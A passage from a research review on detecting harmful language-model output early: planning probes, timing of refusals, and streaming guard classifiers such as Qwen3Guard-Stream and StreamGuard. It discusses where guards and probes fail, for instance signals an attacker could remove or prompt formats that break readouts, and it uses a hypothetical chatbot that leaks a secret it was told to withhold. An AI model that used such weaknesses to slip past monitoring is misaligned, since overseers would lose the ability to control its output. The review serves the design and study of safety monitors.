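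Hanna and Ameisen applied a more demanding test to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Using transcoder features, they suppressed the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, against a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning. Next, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, and had the steered model complete both. If the model had built the steered line around the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme more likely, but the model produced it about equally often from either line.

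Tracing which features influenced which showed that the larger models usually begin the second line with little planning. Towards the end of the line, features that mark "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word became active a little earlier, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night".

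Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, combined both conditions in a formal test. A feature counts as planning for a later word only if it passes two checks:

- The later word is among the tokens that the feature promotes most strongly.
- Subtracting the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the text.

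Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test for planning. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, which counts as improvisation.

The same model did plan on some short programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after "marks". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket at once and the program failed its test. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes at successive tokens of the same task. Nainani and colleagues left some cases undecided, such as when the later word already appeared in the prompt or when the intervention turned the output into nonsense.

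### Why the results differ

Maar and colleagues call planning universal, while Ma and Rui find a causal planning site in only one of 14 models. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count a successful intervention at the last word of the first line, while Ma and Rui count only one at the line break. The stricter definition is safer, because changing the early-layer activations at a last word such as "fright" is close to changing the word in the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only when it was due, using the sound of "fright", would respond just as strongly. When both groups intervened at the line break, both found that Gemma3 27B responds and the Qwen3 models don't.

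The groups also tested for different things. Steering towards "-ight" targets a sound, while Nainani and colleagues require a feature for one particular word. A model that had chosen the sound but not yet the word would pass the first test and fail the second.

The two tests of backward planning differ in sensitivity. In the test by Maar and colleagues, only the last word is missing, so a stock phrase such as "in the night" is enough to restore the rhyme. In the test by Hanna and Ameisen, the steering stays on while the model completes the line, and may be strong enough to determine the ending regardless of the words before it. A slight adjustment shortly before the rhyme could therefore show up in one test but not the other. Maar and colleagues also traced the steering effect in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which usually affect word choice only towards the end of the line. In most of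 these models, the rhyme probably starts to shape the text a few words before it appears, rather than a whole line before.

Differences between models account for the rest. Planning tends to increase with size within a family, but size alone doesn't explain it, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Nobody has yet identified what in the Gemma models' design or training is responsible. The best evidence that a model chooses a specific word a whole line ahead still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and no outside group can check it.

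### How far ahead, and how many futures

The shortest form of planning is one word ahead. To write "an accountant" rather than "a accountant", a model needs some information about the noun when it chooses the article. Hanna and Ameisen prompted their models with "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly in such cases, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports a matching result from probes. When a model chooses between "a" and "an", the following word is among a probe's top five predictions about 90% of the time.

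Longer plans depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. In the other, it received a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from a start to a goal. The researchers compressed the activations for the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, $Z_A$, and did the same for the activations that determine a later token, $Z_B$. They then measured the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

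$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In the grammar task, this fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth generated token. In the path task it stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. Only the trend within each task is meaningful, because the absolute values depend on the set of codes. Another, less interesting reason for the difference is that the list of connections largely determines the path, whereas the start of a sentence leaves its tenth word open. When the prompt fixes the answer, the activations for the prompt will be informative about it.

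A second result from the path task is more of a problem for building an alarm, because it shows that activations can carry information about text the model never writes. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy. When the model wrote one correct path, its activations also carried information about the other, 7.6 times as much as about the decoy on short paths and 1.45 times as much on long ones. These figures are for models trained on ordinary next-token prediction. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists several explanations for signals of this kind. The model may encode how the points are connected, it may have worked out where each option leads, or the decoder that researchers train may itself do the reconstruction.

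The treasure-hunt bot is in a similar position if its instructions include the prize's location and forbid the bot to reveal it. Its activations may represent the bench throughout every conversation, even those in which it doesn't reveal the location. A probe that detects "bench" would then constantly raise false alarms. A useful probe has to detect that the bot is about to name the bench, which is a different and probably weaker signal.

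### Training a model to look ahead

The models discussed so far were trained to predict the next token, and any planning they do is a by-product. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) train planning directly, with a method they call latent lookahead. They explain why with a small Sudoku in which the first blank could be 1 or 3, but must be 1 because a later blank can only be 3. An ordinary model has to write the first digit before it reaches the later blank.

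With latent lookahead, the model pauses at a chosen position. It takes the hidden state from its top layer and feeds it back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed in a sampled token. It repeats this $\tau$ times, which produces $\tau$ latent tokens, $z_1$ to $z_\tau$, that never appear in the text. Attention between them runs in both directions, so the later ones can correct the first. The software then samples one visible token from the first latent position. During training, each latent token has to predict the real token at its own distance. For a pause after token $i$, the added loss is

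$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log p\left(x_{i+j} \mid x_{\le i},\, z_1, \dots, z_\tau\right)$$

where $x_{i+j}$ is the token $j$ places further on.

On 4×4 Sudokus, a two-layer model trained this way solved 93.5%, compared with 78% for the same model with ordinary training and 80% for an ordinary model with 32 layers. On full 9×9 Sudokus the score rose from 12.5% to 35.5%, and on mazes only from 18.5% to 21.5%. When Noci and colleagues added the method to existing language models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results were mixed and overall no better than ordinary training. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model from the start to predict its own hidden states at several time scales, and reports gains on tasks that need longer-range reasoning.

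If a chatbot worked like this, a text guard would have nothing new to read while the model looked ahead, since the prefix would stay the same. The provider, however, could read the latent tokens. Training ties each one to a future word, so passing it through the model's output layer gives a probability for every candidate at that place. Noci and colleagues did this with the Sudokus and saw the first latent token shift from a mixture of digits towards the correct one. With eleven latent tokens after "historian", the treasure-hunt bot would produce a rough draft of its entire last sentence, and a guard could find "bench" in it before "The" reached the screen.

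The draft would be less reliable than a set of rollouts. It gives separate probabilities for each position, so it would mix the words of "under the third bench" with those of "under lock and key". Only the first position becomes visible text, and the model can then choose different words for the rest. Like ordinary activations, the draft would contain no information that the text lacks. So far the method has been tried on puzzles and reasoning problems, and nobody has shown that it gives early warning of harmful text.

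### From rhymes to harmful text

Planning is unusually easy to find in rhymes because the target is a single word, its position is predictable, and the first line determines its sound. A harmful answer, by contrast, can be worded in many ways and begin anywhere. As a control for the effect of rhyme, Ma and Rui trained the same kind of probe on ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, it predicted the coming token no better than word frequencies did, whereas the probes did far better at about the same distance in a couplet.

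A guard doesn't need to know the exact word, however, and broader properties of a text may be detectable further in advance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this on open-ended prose. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories, and another model marked the main events. Each event was labeled by whether it changed a character's inner life, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, a probe predicted the labels of later ones. In all four models, it beat a constant guess for at least four events ahead.

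Jung and colleagues also compared the probes with predictors that received only the text so far, which is the comparison that matters for moderation. The probes predicted the next event better than the text predictors in every model. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the probe scored 0.70 on average precision, a measure of how well it ranks true cases above false ones, while the better text predictor scored 0.61 and a constant guess scored 0.47. From the second event onwards, no probe reliably beat both text predictors. The gap between one event and the next averaged 344 characters, so the advantage covers perhaps a few sentences. Stronger text predictors may reduce this advantage, since the ones tested were simple linear classifiers on top of a general-purpose text embedding, and they note that stronger ones remain to be tested.

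The couplet experiments cannot settle whether a probe outperforms a text guard, because both can read the first line. A probe can give a useful warning from a signal that the model never uses, so the experiments' negative results are not evidence against using probes as alarms. Such a signal is less dependable, though, because an attacker or retraining could remove it without changing what the model writes. For a chatbot, the early choice that matters may be whether to answer or refuse. That decision is much coarser than choosing a rhyme, and its timing can be measured directly.

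## Timing measurements: how early answers and refusals are settled

Answering or refusing is a choice between two outcomes, as is a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers can therefore track a model's preference from token to token and see when it stops changing.

### Scoring both answers at every token

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B questions that it had to answer at the end of its response. In their main task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. The prompt made it fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model was to skip the remaining lines and immediately write a line such as "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

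The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. From these they get the log-odds $\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$, which is positive when "yes" is the favourite. The share of "yes" in the probability of the two answers is $1/(1+e^{-\delta_t})$. Here is an invented run on the question whether 3 + 4 + 6 + 2 is even:

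| The text so far ends with | $\delta_t$ | Share of "yes" | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing written yet) | 2.4 | 92% | yes |
| s1 = 3 + 4 = 7 | −0.8 | 31% | no |
| s2 = 6 + 2 = 8 | 0.5 | 62% | yes |
| total = 7 + 8 = | −1.2 | 23% | no |
| total = 7 + 8 = 15 | −3.1 | 4% | no |
| parity = odd | −9.0 | 0.01% | no |

The model then writes "Verdict: no". The commitment time is found by working backwards from that verdict. "No" has been the preferred answer since just before the total, but the margin there was only 1.2, below the required 2. The model therefore commits at "15". If every word, number, sign and line break is one token, "no" comes eight tokens later, so the lead is eight. The strong preference for "yes" at the start doesn't count because it didn't last.

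### How long the leads are

Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt, the words for the verdict and the question itself. After checking that software could reliably find the verdict in the output, they repeated the experiment with stricter templates.

| Task | Mean lead in tokens | Median lead | Mean lead with stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
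| The same, with a reworded prompt | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 31.1 | 36 if right, 14 if wrong | 13.7 |

The leads were positive throughout, and three other small models also showed positive leads. But the official onset is the verdict, and a reader can often work out the answer sooner. In the invented run, "total = 15" already shows that the sum is odd, eight tokens before the verdict, and "parity = odd" only has to be translated into "no", four tokens before it. The real median leads of nine or ten tokens are close to the eight-token distance. The mean leads from the stricter templates are close to the four-token distance, if those templates kept the same lines. In many parity runs, then, the model may have settled on a verdict only after the text had revealed it, in which case a text guard that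 could tell odd from even could have identified the verdict just as early.

In the comparison task, by contrast, the verdict came after about 37 tokens and the mean lead was 31 tokens, so the model typically committed within the first few tokens, before it had written out either sum. The numbers in the question probably biased it toward one verdict. It gave the wrong verdict on 10 of 64 questions, and in 8 of those it had committed to that verdict beforehand, by 18.6 tokens on average. The measure therefore tracks the model's upcoming output, whether or not it is true, which is also what a guard needs to detect.

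### Why hindsight makes it look easy

In the basic parity task, the favourite changed about four times per run. Zhang and colleagues tested stopping as soon as the margin reached 2 and the favourite had been the same for three tokens, a rule that a guard could apply live. The rule fired in every run, usually near the beginning. In the three parity conditions, the favourite at that point matched the eventual verdict 51% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. It matched 95% of the time in the comparison task, where the favourite seldom changed.

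Rules tuned on some runs and tested on others did much better, identifying the right verdict in 90% to 100% of test runs, though each test had only 19 to 29 runs. All of these rules required a minimum amount of progress before they could fire. In the parity conditions, the reply had to be 65% or 75% of the way to the verdict. That is easy to enforce in a five-line template, but when a guard monitors an ordinary conversation, the reply's final length isn't known in advance.

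The linear readouts had a similar weakness. They followed $\delta_t$ closely within one prompt format, but when Zhang and colleagues trained a readout on the other formats and tested it on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell from about 0.95 to between 0.38 and 0.44. Training on all the formats together brought it back above 0.9. So the activations carry the preference in every format, but a weighted sum fitted to some formats may not detect it in another. A provider would need training examples of the kinds of prompt it expects, which is difficult when some users deliberately look for unusual ones.

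### Answers that a model can reach early in its reasoning

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which leaves more room for an early decision. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection—Extraction Gap*, cut this reasoning off at every tenth of its length and sampled eight continuations from each cut. They counted an answer as recoverable from the first cut where at least six of the eight continuations were correct, or seven for models running without their thinking mode. Across mathematics, science and programming tasks, 52% to 88% of the reasoning came after that point.

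The models reached the threshold later in their reasoning on harder problems. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode reached it after an average of 13% of its reasoning on the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems and 32% on the hardest. For Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, the figures were 31% and 63%.

A control experiment by Wang and Zhu casts doubt on the idea, suggested by these numbers, that the first part of the reasoning fixes the answer. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, continuations from the first tenth of its reasoning were correct 89.0% of the time. The majority answer from eight attempts started from scratch was correct 87.6% of the time. The first tenth of the reasoning therefore contributed almost nothing, and the answer was recoverable mainly because the model was good at the problem. The answer still counts as settled in this report's sense, since nearly all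 continuations lead to it, but the prompt and the model's ability had settled it before the first token. The reasoning mattered more on the harder science questions, where half of the reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 8.8 percentage points over starting from scratch.

Wang and Zhu also don't require the answer to stay recoverable. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B's success rate on the mathematics problems fell from 81% at the halfway point to 68% at the nine-tenths point. They also found 29 problems on which Qwen3-8B reached the right answer and then overwrote it. Zhang and colleagues' definition would not count those answers as commitments. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applies a stricter test to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions about images, requiring the wrong option to take the lead and keep it at every later checkpoint. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this had happened by the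 midpoint of the reasoning in 33.8% of errors, so in most errors the model settled on the wrong option later.

The steps a model writes before its answer can also change the answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had versions of the same model from three training stages continue from each other's written workings on addition problems. All three versions answered more accurately when they continued from the final version's workings.

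### Answering now and answering eventually

Wang and Zhu compared free continuations with forced immediate answers. After the first tenth of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, 70% of the mathematics problems passed the test with free continuations. When they appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and made the model complete the sentence, it was right on only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, all eight free continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50.

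This affects how to read the log-odds measure, because scoring "Verdict: yes" mid-template also tests what the model would say if it had to answer now. Qwen3-4B got every parity question right in the main experiment. If Zhang and colleagues had sampled continuations from the first token, almost all would probably have ended in the correct verdict. By that measure, the verdict was settled about 43 tokens ahead, while the log-odds give a mean lead of 17. The model's immediate preference could waver even though the arithmetic it had yet to write would reliably correct it.

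The free continuations are the better guide for moderation because users see what the model eventually writes. They also take more compute, because each check requires eight or more partial answers. Establishing that an outcome is settled doesn't identify the outcome, and a text guard given only the question would have to do the calculation itself to determine it.

### What an early readout picks up

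A readout before the answer can mislead, as shown by a question with an obvious but wrong answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 answers, and the rate was between 85% and 100% in every sampled condition, with thinking on or off. The prompt alone therefore nearly settles the recommendation.

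Jo then examined 22 of the answers with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that went on to recommend walking and 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. On activations from unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" 17% of the time. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. The oracle's answers may also reflect that the question brings walking to mind. In either case, an alarm based on these readings would have been wrong about five of the six replies that recommended driving.

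The evidence is thin because it covers only one model, one question, one layer, and 22 replies that Jo did not choose at random. The readings showed no statistically significant trend as the recommendation approached. They also depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the oracle. With the recommendation already in the text, the oracle identified "walk" in 2 of 16 cases when the question was open-ended and in 11 of 16 when it offered a choice between walking and driving.

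Another possibility is that a probe for the final answer responds to whichever answer the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles where the model discusses several candidate answers by name before choosing one. They trained two probes on the same activations of Qwen3.5-4B, taken just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the name about to appear 97% of the time. The other identified the final answer 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. The final answer became readable only shortly before the model stated it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens ahead, 39% four tokens ahead and 86% one token ahead.

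This isn't true of every model and task. Han and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with thinking on, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. They changed the model, task and probe at once, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

A probe that detects only the next mention may be enough for a guard. If the treasure-hunt bot names the bench, it has revealed the secret, even if it later concludes something else. But such a probe would give only a few tokens of warning, and a provider could get the same protection by holding back a few tokens of text.

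### Refusing or complying

The measurement closest to moderation concerns the decision to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that look suspicious. For each prompt, they sampled eight reasoning traces, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. Four guard classifiers then labeled every answer as a refusal or not.

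If a share $q$ of the eight answers from one cut are refusals, the cut gets a score of $4q(1-q)$. The score is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the average score was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the reasoning continued. On average, then, nearly all answers from the same short prefix agree on whether to refuse. But the average can hide exceptions, since it would also be 0.2 if one prefix in five were evenly split and the rest unanimous.

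Ri and colleagues appear to have had the models answer directly from the shortened reasoning instead of finishing it. The score measures only whether answers from reasoning cut at the same point agree with each other. A model that always complied after 20% of its reasoning and always refused after all of it would score 0 at both points, although its decision had reversed.

Two further experiments suggest that such reversals are uncommon. In one, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with thinking off, and took the majority outcome of each set. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, thinking left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where thinking did change the outcome, three models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, so thinking didn't make the models better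 at telling the two apart.

In the other experiment, they looked for places where the reasoning changes its stance, for example from "this is dangerous" to "I can help with that". This happened in 15% to 34% of the traces. They sampled 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it. In about three quarters of cases, at least 95% of the answers sampled before the change already had the same outcome, either refusing or complying. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. Nearly all of the others moved it in the direction the text suggested.

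### What this allows an early check to do

Many products hide the reasoning and show only the final answer. If the decision to comply is usually settled a fifth of the way through the reasoning, a provider can act during the rest of it, before the user sees any of the answer. In a 1,000-token trace, that leaves 800 tokens, far more than any lead in the verdict experiments. A probe on the first reasoning token also predicts the outcome fairly well. A check made before any reasoning would still be wrong for some prompts, up to 30% in the worst case if it assumed that reasoning never changes the outcome.

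When a model answers without reasoning first, the text quickly shows whether it will refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes software that generates the first few tokens greedily, compares them with known refusal openings such as "I cannot help", and lets the model write more freely only if they don't match. A text guard can read the same opening words, so for plain refusals it would gain little from also reading the activations.

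But a model that is about to comply will not necessarily give a harmful answer. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts and refused only 6% of the harmless ones. An alarm that fired whenever this model was about to comply would stop almost every answer. The signal helps only when combined with a judgement about the prompt. If a request is clearly dangerous, the provider has good reason to stop the model at an early sign of compliance and can let it continue at an early sign of refusal.

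Ri and colleagues measured whether the model will answer, while the verdict, car-wash and image experiments measured which of a few options, known to the researchers in advance, it will give. Wang and Zhu's mathematics problems have many possible answers but only one correct answer each. Their programming tasks come closest to a long harmful answer, because any program that passes the tests counts as correct. The models reached the threshold on these tasks after 12% to 15% of their output, soon after the first check at 10%. By then it was settled that a working program would follow, but not which one, since two programs can pass the same tests and share almost no lines. A guard could still use such a forecast, because it doesn't need the exact wording.

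None of these experiments measured when a harmful passage becomes settled within an otherwise acceptable answer. Suppose a visitor asks the treasure-hunt bot what the hunt is like, and all 100 sampled continuations give a friendly reply, but only 30 name the bench where the prize is hidden. The bot's decision to comply was settled from the start, but whether it will reveal the location is not. If the visitor had asked where the prize is, complying would itself be the leak, and a check on the first few tokens could catch it. With the friendly question, the same check shows only that the bot is about to help, so the guard has to keep reading.

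## Benchmark tests of guards that read the text

A guard that keeps reading as a reply is generated has to score unfinished text, and what the score means depends on the labels in the guard's training data. A person or a classifier can fairly easily label a finished reply safe or unsafe, but nobody can say for certain whether an unfinished one such as "The prize is under" is the start of a leak. Developers use several methods to label unfinished replies, and the choice affects how early the guard can flag a reply.

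### Four ways to label the same reply

This example uses the treasure-hunt bot's full reply, which names the bench, and 1 means unsafe. The future risks in the last column are invented, but they are consistent with the earlier example, where 30 of 100 continuations of "The prize is under" name the bench.

| The text so far ends with | Label of the finished reply | Label of the latest word | Boundary label | Future risk |
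|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (first word) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| … by a local historian. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The prize | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| is under | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| third | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| bench | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| the rose garden. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The simplest scheme copies the finished reply's label to every prefix. Kavumba and colleagues object that it marks words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they open an unsafe response. With a large training set, this matters less than it seems to. Suppose the set also contains harmless replies that share their first 22 words with the leak but continue with "lock and key". The shared prefixes then appear with both labels. For each one, the score that minimizes the usual training loss is the share of replies starting with it that leak. If that share is 30%, the guard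 learns to output 0.3, which is the future risk.

Copying the final label therefore means estimating future risk from a single continuation, which gives a very noisy estimate. At a true risk of 0.3, one yes-or-no label has a standard error of 0.46, compared with 0.11 for an average over 16 continuations. The estimate also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless replies the developers collected. According to Kavumba and colleagues, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on such labels.

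Word-by-word labels instead mark whether the latest word belongs to a harmful passage. In the table, "prize" gets a 1 although it reveals nothing, and "in" gets a 0 although the reply has already revealed the secret. A guard trained on these labels has to combine its predictions for single words before it can classify the reply.

Boundary labels are 0 until the text becomes unsafe (the onset) and 1 from then on. Even a guard that reproduced them perfectly would not flag the reply at "third", where 98 of 100 continuations leak. Only future risk rises before the onset, so a guard trained on it can flag a committed reply while the text is still harmless.

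Boundary and future-risk labels also take more computation to produce than the others, because developers usually get them by sampling continuations from many points in each reply. Sampling 16 continuations after every word of the 29-word reply would produce 464, and a classifier would then have to judge each one. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, cites this computation as a reason to learn from whole-response labels instead.

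### Counting harmful words

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses word-by-word labels. It introduces FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, and the Streaming Content Monitor, a guard trained on that dataset.

They began with about 43,600 responses, some from an existing safety dataset and others from a model without safety training. Three moderation services voted on whether each newly generated response was harmful. To find the harmful words, they first compared the probabilities that a safety-trained and an uncensored version of the same model gave to each word, and then asked a strong language model. Neither method gave reasonable labels when they checked the results by hand. Instead, they had a language model label each sentence and marked all nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. This rule marks about a third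 of the words in harmful responses to harmful prompts.

The cleaning step probably made the dataset easier. Li and colleagues kept a harmless response only if the language model had judged every one of its sentences harmless, which cut the number of harmless responses from 29,564 to 16,245. The discarded responses would have included some with a sentence that looks bad on its own but is fine in context, and those are the responses that a streaming guard is most likely to stop by mistake.

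The guard trains on two levels of labels at once. One part of the network scores each token, and a second part, which the developers remove after training, scores the whole response from its last token. The training loss combines both with a third term:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}, \qquad L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

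Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the estimated probability that the whole response is harmful, and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any single token. The third term penalizes a guard that scores a response as harmful but scores no token in it as harmful. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 when the highest token score is 0.2 and falls to 0.09 when that score is 0.9.

Li and colleagues present this as a way to make each token's score reflect what may follow. The term may help with that indirectly, because both parts share an underlying network. But it requires only that some token get a high score, so a flag on the last word satisfies it as well as a flag on the first. The term does improve accuracy, since removing it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter guard's macro F1, a measure explained below, from 97.9 to 92.5.

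During generation, the guard stops the response once it has flagged $k$ tokens, which need not be adjacent. If it reproduced the table's labels exactly, with "is" counted as a function word, it would stop at "prize" with $k = 1$ and at "bench" with $k = 3$. The count never resets, so mistaken flags add up in a long reply. If the guard wrongly flagged one token in a hundred, a harmless 500-token reply would collect five flags on average, enough to stop it at any $k$ up to 5. A larger $k$ reduces such mistakes but lets more harmful words through. As Li and colleagues raised $k$, precision (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful responses that the guard stopped) fell from about 99% to 91%.

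F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful responses with the F1 for harmless ones. The table compares the monitor with ordinary classifiers built on the same Qwen2.5 models.

| Size of the guard | Ordinary classifier, finished response | Ordinary classifier, after every token | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
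| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The middle column shows why a guard needs training on unfinished text. When Li and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter classifier, which was trained only on finished responses, after every token, it stopped 37% of the harmless responses. The monitor of the same size stopped 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 2.8% of the harmful ones. It also did better than the classifier that reads finished responses, but probably mainly because that classifier performed poorly, doing worse than its two smaller versions.

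On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. The harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% of a typical one is roughly 75 words. Li and colleagues didn't measure how many of those words were already harmful. Harmful words are spread fairly evenly over the responses, so many responses must turn harmful near the start, and a stop at 18% can come well after that. The rule also requires $k$ flagged tokens before it stops a response. If the flags are correct and each word is shown immediately, the reader has seen at least $k - 1$ harmful words by then.

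There is some evidence that the monitor uses cues that come before the harm. Li and colleagues describe a response that calls poaching illegal and damaging, then says "However" and gives a step-by-step guide. Conjunctions were more common among the words the monitor flagged early than among those at which it finally stopped, which suggests that it detects such shifts. The test responses came from the same collection and labelling process as the training data, so high scores were easier to achieve than they would be on a new provider's traffic.

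### Finding the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a text guard from the developers of the Qwen models, and later work often compares other guards against it. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it on boundary labels in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The guard classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial, using "controversial" for content whose safety depends on context or policy. It counts controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

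To find the boundary in a harmful response, Zhao and colleagues cut the response after each token and had several language models continue from there. A larger-context version of the guard, which reads finished responses, then classified the results. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were classified as unsafe or controversial. This threshold agreed well with human judgements in a pilot study.

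Many of these candidates came too early, because some models write harmful continuations so often that even a harmless prefix can pass the 85% mark. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges whether the prefix alone is unsafe, without predicting what comes next. The boundary is the first token that passes both tests, and every token from the boundary on gets the label of the whole response.

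In the treasure-hunt reply, "the" fails the first test with a future risk of 0.75. "Third" passes it with 0.98 but fails the second, because nobody has mentioned a bench yet. "Bench" passes both. The second test removes the prefixes where the models are committed to the harm but the text doesn't yet show it. Zhao and colleagues had good reason to remove them, because they can look the same as harmless prefixes. But the guard learns to classify them as safe, even though its developers had already collected the evidence that they were dangerous.

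Once trained, the guard stops a response only when it flags two tokens in a row, so that one alarming word doesn't end a harmless reply. This rule exposes the user to one more token. If the guard correctly flags "bench", it can't stop the response until it has also flagged the next token, "in".

Qwen3Guard-Stream loses a little accuracy by reading unfinished text. The 8-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 81.1 on seven English response benchmarks, against 83.9 for the version that reads finished responses. Both averages use the better of the strict and loose modes on each benchmark, but a provider couldn't know in advance which mode would do better on its own traffic.

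To test the guard's timing, Zhao and colleagues asked annotators to mark where responses became unsafe. The annotators seldom agreed on the exact token, so they marked the earliest unsafe sentence instead, and Zhao and colleagues dropped the responses on which the annotators still disagreed. That left 813 ordinary responses and 569 that included the model's reasoning. The guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence in about 86% of the ordinary responses. Reasoning was harder because it is long and loosely structured. In about 67% of the responses with reasoning, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens.

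Zhao and colleagues also combined the guard with a system that holds back text in a 40-token buffer. When the guard flags the text, the system rewinds and tries again, up to five times. They tested it with Qwen3-4B on mostly harmful prompts. The share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. The system added an average delay of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

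### Training on future risk

StreamGuard (Kavumba and colleagues, April 2026) learns to predict future risk directly, without using a boundary. Its training target for a prefix is the average harm score of 16 continuations, four from each model in the pool. For the last token of a response, the target is the response's own label. In use, the guard triggers after two consecutive scores above 0.5, a rule taken from Qwen3Guard-Stream.

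The harm scores come from the Qwen3Guard model that reads finished responses, so StreamGuard inherits that model's judgments of what is harmful, including its mistakes. Kavumba and colleagues also sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their training sets came from such prompts. StreamGuard therefore did not learn from cases like the treasure hunt, where a friendly question leads to a leak. Such cases are also rare in FineHarm, where only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses answer a harmless prompt.

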